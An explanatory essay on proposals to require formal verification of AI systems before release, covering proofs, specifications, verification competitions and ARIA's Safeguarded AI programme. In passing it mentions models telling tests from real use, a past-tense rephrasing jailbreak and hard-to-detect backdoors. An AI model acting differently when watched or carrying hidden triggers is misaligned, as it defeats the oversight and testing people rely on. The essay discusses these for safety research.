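# Requiring formal verification of AI systems before deployment, and the cost of delaying release

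## What would it mean to require formal verification of an AI system?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely written requirement, called a specification, in every case the specification covers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), chip designers now use such methods routinely, and engineers also use them to find bugs and security holes in software.

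Some researchers want to require developers to formally verify powerful AI systems before deploying them. Deployment includes both public release and a company's use of a model in its own business, outside of testing. How demanding the requirement would be depends heavily on what kind of thing an AI system is and on what exactly its developer would have to prove.

### Learned systems and written programs

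A programmer writing conventional software spells out the steps, and a colleague can read them and ask what each one is for. Developers of general-purpose AI instead choose the structure of a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, and run a training procedure over a vast number of examples. When the network gets an example wrong, the procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. These strengths, or weights, make up most of the model's parameters. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

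A neural network is a program that does ordinary arithmetic, so in principle people can prove things about it as they can about any other program. Albarghouthi gives a small example that takes a number x and returns max(0, 2x + 1), the larger of 0 and 2x + 1. The 2 and the 1 are the network's parameters, which training would set.

In practice, large AI models are hard to verify because of their size and because their individual parameters have no clear purpose. The best-known verified program of any complexity is seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of lower-level code. People wrote those lines for reasons that a proof can use. A large model spreads its information across many units, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behavior.

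It is also hard to specify what to prove. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial. No comparable definition exists for a correct translation from English to Hindi, or for a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks to do such tasks. Albarghouthi concludes that proving full correctness is unrealistic for learned systems. That leaves narrower properties to prove, such as that a robot controlled by a network never exceeds a certain speed.

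### Testing and proving

Suppose a delivery robot has a software speed limiter that receives a requested speed x, in kilometers per hour, and outputs min(x, 30), the smaller of x and 30. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 30.

A tester might request 12, 29.9, 30, 31 and 500 and get 12, 29.9, 30, 30 and 30, which are all correct. But if a programmer had left in a line that lets a request of exactly 47.25 through unchanged, the limiter would still pass these five tests. It would also pass five million more if none of them requested 47.25.

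The proof has two cases. If x is at most 30, the output is x, which is at most 30. If x is greater than 30, the output is 30. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 30. Anyone who tried this proof on the faulty version would get stuck on the second case, where the output is not always 30, and would find the stray line.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He argued that anyone who wants assurance that a mechanism has no bugs has to reason about its internal structure.

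A chatbot accepts any text, so its testers sample an even smaller fraction of the inputs it might receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an attack that such testing can miss, in which researchers got around models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Models have also become more likely to distinguish between tests and real use. This is a problem for testing, because test results are informative only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. A proof over all inputs would not depend on that assumption.

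Testing does keep one advantage. A test runs the real system, whereas a proof is about a mathematical description of it.

### The parts of a proof

Seshia and colleagues describe the usual procedure as giving a program, called a verifier or prover, a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The program then outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a specific case in which the system violates the property.

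The system to be verified is one line for the limiter, but for a neural network it is the full arithmetic with every weight filled in. The limiter is itself a tiny network, since min(x, 30) equals 30 − max(0, 30 − x), and the two cases of the proof are the on and off states of its single unit. Each additional unit of this kind can double the number of cases. With 60 units there may be more than a billion billion, so verifiers are designed to avoid listing them all. A proof also applies only to the specific weights it covers. Developers often continue training a model after release, and the old proof does not cover the updated model.

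The specification usually has two halves: a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the standard form for a network f:

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

For the limiter, P(x) is "x is a number" and Q(f(x)) is "f(x) is at most 30".

This specification leaves a lot out. A limiter that always outputs 0 would meet it, but the robot would never move. Adding a requirement that the output equal x whenever x is at most 30 would rule out that limiter. However, a limiter that drops to 0 for any request above 30 would still pass, and the robot would brake hard in traffic. Albarghouthi, like some other researchers, thinks writing specifications is harder than verifying them. He writes that even the carefully chosen properties Katz and colleagues verified for a network that steers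 aircraft away from collisions do not account for every possible scenario.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The proof about the limiter assumes that the motor obeys the command and that both use the same units, and it doesn't cover what happens when the robot rolls down a steep hill. Proofs about real systems assume more. The assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include working hardware, about 340 lines of correct assembly code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines of correct start-up code. The project regards the list as an achievement because a skeptic can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines. It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because they are much more likely to cause trouble.

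For an AI system that acts in the world, the biggest assumption is the environment model, or world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings that the verifier uses to derive what the system's actions may cause. Seshia and colleagues suggest that, for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables such a model would need, let alone describe how they behave.

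Finally, someone has to check the proof. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but confirming that each step follows from the ones before is routine for a computer. Some provers therefore produce a proof certificate, a record that a small, trusted program can check without repeating the search. seL4 uses a prover that supports this kind of separate checking. A regulator would then not have to trust or understand the developer's prover. But the check would not establish whether the specification was the right one or whether the assumptions hold outside the computer.

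### What a missing proof means

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. Research on neural networks often uses a slightly more demanding definition of completeness, under which the verifier must produce either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024).

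Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. One simple technique, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. For the limiter with requests x between 0 and 100, it correctly finds that the output lies between 0 and 30. If a programmer adds x to the result and then subtracts it again, the output doesn't change, but interval arithmetic computes a range of 0 to 130 after the addition and −100 to 130 after the subtraction. It can no longer prove that the output stays at or below 30, because it doesn't track that the x added and the x subtracted are the same number.

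Under a verification requirement, an unsound verifier could approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one could hold back a safe system. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) confirms that an incomplete method may find no proof even when the specification is true. A complete verifier would not fully solve this, since it is only guaranteed to finish in a finite time, which can be longer than anyone can wait. So the lack of a proof is weak evidence that a system is unsafe, yet under the rule it would be enough to keep the system out of use.

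### Two meanings of "verification"

"Verification" has a different meaning in arms control than in computer science. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use it to mean checking that all parties follow agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it to mean processes that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to an agreement. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines "AI verification" as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. "Compliance monitoring" is a less confusing name for all three.

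The tools Baker and colleagues discuss have little in common with theorem proving. They include security features in AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, power sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. These could help show which model a country is running, but would not by themselves prove what the model will do.

Suppose a treaty required a proof for the speed limiter. Formal verification would be the work of going through the two cases. Inspectors would also need compliance monitoring to find out whether the robots on another country's streets really run that limiter. A worldwide verification requirement would need both, because a flawless proof doesn't help if a different program is driving the robot. Baker and colleagues point out that even when monitors can confirm that everyone obeyed a technical rule, it takes a separate analysis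 to tell whether the rule addressed the danger that prompted it.

### Five choices the rule has to make

"AI must be formally verified before release" is a slogan until someone settles five things.

A verification requirement must specify which systems it covers. One common proposal is to cover systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a fixed threshold would soon need revising as training runs grow. The drafters must also decide whether the requirement applies to the model alone or to the whole system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with filters, web access and other software. Finally, they must decide whether to cover use inside the developer's own company, where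 outsiders can see least.

**Which property must the developer prove?** Seshia and colleagues think it should be straightforward to specify that a car must keep a minimum distance from any object, but they have no comparable specification for the part of the car that distinguishes humans from other objects.

A rule requiring formal verification would need to set a standard of proof. It could require a guarantee for every input or only a bound on the probability of failure, and the proof could cover a simplified design or the code that actually runs. The rule would also need to specify which assumptions are acceptable and whether a method that is only "probably sound" is enough.

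Those who could check the verification include the developer, a hired auditor, a national regulator and an international body. Proof certificates make part of the job easy, but the checker would still need an exact description of the system. For a neural network that normally includes the weights, which many companies guard closely. People would also have to review the specification and the assumptions.

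A verification requirement in one country leaves developers free to deploy elsewhere. States may be unwilling to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, which is the main reason supporters of such requirements turn to treaties.

Changing just one of these answers can transform the rule. Suppose every country required a national regulator to check a proof before a delivery robot steered by a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could go into use. The proof would have to show that, for every input, no speed command above 30 reaches the motor. Developers could comply in an afternoon by placing the limiter between the model and the motor and submitting the two-case proof. They could do this whether the model had a thousand parameters or a trillion, because the proof works for any x the model could request.

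A second rule could keep the same robots, standard of proof, regulator and territory, and change only the property to be proved. The developer would have to prove that no command from the model will ever lead to an injury. This would require a mathematical definition of injury, a world model that covers pedestrians, cyclists, weather and worn brakes, and a proof about how the model responds to all of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviors. Until they can, the second rule would keep almost all of these robots off the streets, including any that are safe.

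## Who has proposed such a requirement, and why?

Some supporters of a verification requirement accept that it could prevent the release of useful systems. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a United States Senate subcommittee that the provider of an AI system should have to show that it meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

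Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of several prominent researchers who want proofs of safety for AI. They disagree about what developers should prove, and about whether proof should be a research goal, a requirement under national law or a condition that applies worldwide.

### Russell and the burden of proof

Russell starts from how governments treat other risky products. They require makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines to demonstrate safety before selling them. He also lists sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him face far more regulations than AI does. In his spoken remarks, which CHAI's *AI Regulation* (2023) reproduces, he predicted that developers would call it too hard to stop language models from defaming people or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and he told the senators that this "is no excuse."

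These precedents show who should supply the evidence, but not that it should be mathematical. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes Russell comparing AI with aircraft, which need an airworthiness certificate, and with medicines, which need extensive clinical trials. A clinical trial tests a sample of patients, so a regulator could follow the example of medicines closely without ever requiring a mathematical proof.

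In his July 2023 testimony, Russell predicted that researchers will eventually develop provably safe and beneficial forms of AI, "which can then be mandated". Under this plan, developers would not have to prove safety until the technology exists, and regulators would have to rely on ordinary rules until then. By December he wanted some proofs required sooner. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) conceded that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He proposed that regulators "at minimum require proofs" that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people.

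Russell did not define "proofs" there, and some of these behaviors would be much easier to specify than others. An engineer can describe copying a file in terms of what a computer does, but whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person. Russell called the four prohibitions necessary but not sufficient for safety. He expected them to have the added benefit of making developers do more research on how to make AI predictable and controllable.

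### Machines that run only what carries a proof

A legal duty does little to stop people who ignore the law. Russell told the senators that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible", but that very few producers make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested building chips that check software before running it. At first a chip might only check for a digital signature from an authorized software producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program would come with its own proof of safety, and the chip would run the program only if the proof was valid, whereas today's computers run anything that isn't known to be malicious.

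Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, who works at Beneficial AI Research, made this idea the center of a larger plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The basic unit of the plan is the "provably compliant system", which is any combination of hardware, software and social arrangements that provably meets a formal specification. The software part is proof-carrying code, a technique that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s.

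In the speed limiter example from the previous section, the programmer would ship the limiter with its two-case proof. The robot's processor would run a small checker over the proof and start the limiter only if every step held. Nobody could write a valid proof for the faulty version that lets a request of 47.25 through, so that version would never run. The robot's owner wouldn't have to trust the programmer or know who they were.

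Tegmark and Omohundro want proof checks at each step from a computation to a physical harm. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, and spread it by drone. Under their plan, the design program would output only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, and data centers would run only certified AI programs. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof before they operated. An attacker would have to get past all of these checks.

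Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that powerful systems deployed under this plan will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still do the learning. Developers would then turn what the networks had learned into conventional code, either by having the AI that learned it write the code or by having a second AI take the trained network apart and translate it. Tegmark and Omohundro see a problem with the first method, because an AI that can put all its own knowledge into code may have to be at least as capable as a human, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late. They don't expect the translated code to perform worse than the network, but they argue for this in general terms and don't demonstrate it on a large model.

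Their boldest claim is in the paper's subtitle, which calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds humans in all areas). They support it with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They argue that because even the largest computer has a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

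The reasoning holds for a finite machine that someone has described exactly, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But the reasoning is about whether a proof exists, and a regulator would know only whether the developer had found one.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 other researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, described what their approaches have in common in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components: a world model, a safety specification that determines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence others can audit.

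One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust, a newer programming language. Suppose a C program looks up prices in a table of ten, numbered 0 to 9. If someone requests item 5,000, the program may read whatever is stored where that item would be in the computer's memory, which could be a password.

The world model here covers the possible inputs and an attacker's abilities. For example, it might include an attacker who can request any whole number but cannot alter the program or the machine. The specification requires the Rust program to return the same price as the C program for requests from 0 to 9, and never to read anything outside the table. The language model then writes a Rust version that first checks the number and returns an error if it isn't between 0 and 9. A theorem prover, acting as the verifier, confirms that the program meets both requirements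 for every whole number and issues a proof certificate. Because the guarantee is about the program, nobody has to prove anything about the language model that wrote it, however large or opaque that model is.

The same three components are much harder to provide for another of their examples, an AI that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesize. The specification would require it to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept those that benefit health. The world model would have to represent how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

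They deal with doubtful world models by putting the doubt into the guarantee. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the system should stay safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, 1,000 steps give a guarantee of about 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, the same proof gives only about 37%. The figure reflects the model's weakness, provided that someone can estimate ε.

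The framework is also broader than formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but level 8 is still a kind of testing, with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities remains unexplored. A rule based on their framework might therefore allow some evidence that a strict verification requirement would not.

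### The argument for the rule

Taken together, these authors supply an argument with four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction.
2. Tests can miss dangerous things that a capable system will do later.
3. A proof covers every case within its scope.
4. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check.

Therefore developers should have to supply a proof before they deploy a powerful AI system.

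To support the first premise, the authors cite a 2023 statement in which many leading AI researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the cost of their plan with a world economy of about $105 trillion a year, and ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. If the premise is right, even a very expensive precaution could be worth it. But the premise supports any precaution that works, including a ban or a strict licensing system, not just formal verification.

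The evidence for the second premise is good. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cite research showing that someone can plant a backdoor in a model and make the backdoor cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Even sound test results can go out of date when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. The premise is a reason not to rely on tests alone, but by itself it would support never deploying the system as much as it would support requiring verification.

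The fourth premise makes the rule practical. Proofs can be hard to find because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With two possible values per symbol, there are about a trillion candidates of length 40. But the program that checks a proof can be short, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a general-purpose one of 300 lines of code. A regulator could therefore let even a deceptive AI search for the proof, since a correct checker would reject any supposed proof of a false claim.

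The third premise matters most because it is the only one that favors proof over other strict precautions. It is also easy to accept too quickly because it is true almost by definition. The argument works only if a proof can cover the catastrophic harms in the first premise, which requires people to write a specification that rules them out and a world model that predicts them. Russell said in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk.

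Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans must also be predictable enough to model. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. The second point seems right to me, though an explicit assumption can still be false.

 

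Some proponents also think proof has political advantages. Outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, which they can't do with a company's private judgment that its model is fine. Because anyone can check a proof, rivals who distrust each other could still rely on one another's proofs.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme to try to make this work, led by David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof had cleared it for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

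Frontier models would do much of the work. Some would help human experts write the world model and the specification, with people auditing every change. Others would search for proofs, and a further training process would produce a network that is easier to verify. A small checker, itself formally verified, would then accept or reject the certificate. One sample specification reads, in simplified form:

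P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The comparison with doing nothing keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. It also means that harms the AI fails to prevent don't count.

Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would lead to a global scientific consensus that frontier AI should be used only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought states and companies might then keep to this approach out of self-interest, if it made powerful AI safe to release in less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Otherwise, they would have a reason to abandon it.

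By April 2025 nine teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a specialist team to develop new AI abilities, and moved its £18 million into tools for modeling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop.

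ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one.

The new thesis came out in May 2026 under a new director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme will instead work on making society more resilient. Its first focus is cybersecurity, where ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure.

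ARIA called off the programme's large physical demonstrations before they began and put more money into proof tools, so its change of plan is poor evidence that the proofs can't be done. It is better evidence about the politics, because the original route to worldwide adoption needed the main players to wait for up to 15 years, and the programme's leaders concluded within about two years that AI was moving too fast for that.

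### Research goal, legal duty or worldwide rule

These proposals are often cited together but have different aims. Safeguarded AI is a research programme that, even in 2024, was meant to persuade developers and governments by example, and Ammann now aims for tools that others will choose to adopt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is also mainly a research agenda, but it includes a legal principle that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not be the only way to do so.

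In his December statement to the US Senate, Russell calls for a legal duty, with regulators requiring proofs about particular forbidden behaviors right away. Internationally, he asks for a coordinating body and joint safety research. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, also asked US lawmakers to license the most advanced general-purpose systems and to make developers prove them suitable for release. "Prove" here has its legal sense, so a developer might meet that burden with audits and test results.

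Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to proposing a worldwide verification requirement. They write that there "must be global industry standards" requiring proofs to be checked before powerful hardware runs any code, and every provider of such hardware would have to comply. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, except that the chips would enforce the standards. They say society would agree on the standards, but they do not set out a treaty for countries to reach that agreement or deal with a state that built chips without the check.

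## What can be proved about AI systems today?

Researchers can prove narrow facts about neural networks, mostly small ones, but nobody can yet prove much about how a frontier model will behave. Researchers can prove much broader facts about conventional software, and since 2025 AI models have made those proofs far cheaper by writing them.

### A proof about a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

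h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer has to prove that y is always greater than 0.5.

Interval arithmetic is enough for the proof here. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂. Therefore y is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

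If the requirement were y > 0.7, the same calculation could not prove it, because it only shows that y is at least 0.6. But y never gets that low. For y to be 0.6, h₂ would have to be 0.8, which happens only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₁ would have to be 0.2, which happens only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though they share their inputs.

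A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- If x₁ > x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

So y is always at least 0.8, which proves both requirements. If the requirement were y > 0.9, the verifier could refute it with the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 0.4.

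Only h₁ needed a split. The input to h₂, x₁ + x₂, is always positive here, so h₂ is always on. The input to h₁, x₁ − x₂, can have either sign, so h₁ can be on or off. Only undecided units like h₁ can double the number of cases.

Modern verifiers avoid most of this splitting by using better bounds. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, for example, max(0, z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 0.1. Using that line for h₁ gives

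y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0.7,

which just misses proving y > 0.7 without any split. The verifier then splits one undecided unit, computes new bounds for each half, and stops as soon as the bounds are good enough. This is called branch and bound. A verifier that is lucky with its bounds may need a few dozen cases where the worst case would be astronomical.

### What verifiers can do in a competition

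The best measurements come from an annual contest for these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 11 teams and 30 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

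The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
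| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | Advice to pilots follows set rules | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Mid-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

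The collision-avoidance networks show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first tried to verify them, a single problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems, each within two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the 138-million-parameter network but only 61.5% of those for transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. One likely reason is that some of the large network's problems change only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain more complicated operations than max(0, z). The transformers had already been simplified to two or three layers to make the problems easier, but the problems were also harder than average because they excluded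 images that a basic method could handle.

Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This could be a real advance, but the problems' designers warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier, because they removed most of the problems with counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one input do not change the output. For example, a proof might show that the label for a picture of a cat stays "cat" as long as no color value changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. The proof covers every version of the picture altered within that limit, but not a second photograph of the same cat.

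Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks may be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for some of the best networks trained this way, on a standard test with ten kinds of image. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per color value labeled about 84% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 60% to 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to about 57% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on up to 14% of images, depending on the network.

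The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty on the main track. The winner received one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its two developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. If these programs produced proof certificates, a regulator could check their results without trusting the programs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Supporters of a verification requirement count on an easy independent check, which is not yet standard for neural networks.

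### The gap between these networks and frontier models

A frontier model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the competition and 13 million times the size of the competition's transformers. Faster computers would help, but they would not be enough on their own to verify a model that large, because each undecided unit can double the work.

The properties are also much narrower than anything supporters want to prove about a frontier model. The systems in the competition that come closest to a chatbot are two sentence classifiers. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with requests for medical advice. To build a problem, the designers took a sentence, generated reworded versions, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing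 all those lists, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

These proofs cover a classifier of about 4,000 parameters and leave out the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording of the sentence that the designers had not thought of might also fall outside the box. Even so, the property was false in 662 of the 1,080 problems. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to a real sentence.

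One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems, which a developer could do today. The proof would show that the filter catches certain inputs, but the model behind it would remain unverified.

### Certificates for controllers

Unlike an image classifier, which produces one output per picture, a network that controls a machine produces outputs continually, and each one affects the network's next input. Its developer therefore has to rule out failures after any number of steps.

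Suppose a network drives a delivery robot's motor. Every second the robot loses 10% of its speed v to friction, and the network adds a push u of between 0 and 2.5 kilometers per hour:

next speed = 0.9v + u.

The developer wants to prove that the robot, starting from rest, never exceeds 30. The developer can do this by showing that its speed never exceeds 25. From any speed up to 25, the next speed is at most 0.9 × 25 + 2.5 = 25. Since the robot starts at 0, no step can take it above 25, so it never reaches 30. Simulating an hour of driving would not prove this, because it would not rule out a higher speed in the second hour.

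This argument uses a barrier function, here B(v) = v − 25. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or less wherever the system can start.
2. B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for proving that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If a thermostat halves the temperature error e every minute, then e² is a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value every minute.

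Such a function is easier to check than to find, because the check concerns only one step, whereas finding it means searching an unlimited range of candidates. Even for the robot, a line at 20 would have failed, since a robot moving at 20 could speed up to 20.5. With several variables, the boundary may be a curved surface that nobody can write down by hand. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the certificate, and a verifier checks the conditions. Ammann explains that this leaves the hard search to AI while the checker stays small and trusted.

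The check still has to cover every state in the operating region, which gets harder as the number of variables grows. In the 2026 competition, one set of 12 problems used certificates for systems with two to six variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving half and refuting half. Another set of 80 problems concerned a simplified drone controlled by a network with only 275 parameters, and two tools settled them all. A second small network modeled the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if that network matches how the drone flies.

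These results are closer to a useful safety guarantee than robustness around a single picture is, because they cover a whole region of operation and any length of time. They still depend on a world model, but people can write one for a drone.

### Proofs about conventional software

Conventional programs are easier to reason about than large networks, but until recently proofs about them took years of expert work. The operating-system kernel seL4 is the standard example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report that the original proof took about 20 person-years and ran to roughly 200,000 lines, about 23 times the length of the C code. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years, at an estimated $350 per line of code, or about $3 million in total. The two estimates probably count different parts of the work.

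The seL4 project also found that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. A system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would therefore take about 100 times the work, or between 1,200 and 2,000 person-years, unless its designers could divide it into parts and verify them separately.

CompCert is a verified compiler. It translates C into the instructions a processor runs, with a proof that the translation does not change what a program does. It has been in development for roughly 20 years, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026).

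Proofs of this kind have held up in practice. In a programme called HACMS, the US military research agency DARPA had security testers attack real systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained verified components such as seL4. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks. This result has the usual limits of testing, but it is evidence that the assumptions behind the proofs were good enough to hold against skilled attackers.

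### AI models that write proofs

AI systems have improved very quickly at writing proofs about software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs meet them. The models succeeded on 82.2% of problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The success rate was 44.2% in Verus, which works on Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean, where the writer has to supply more of the reasoning.

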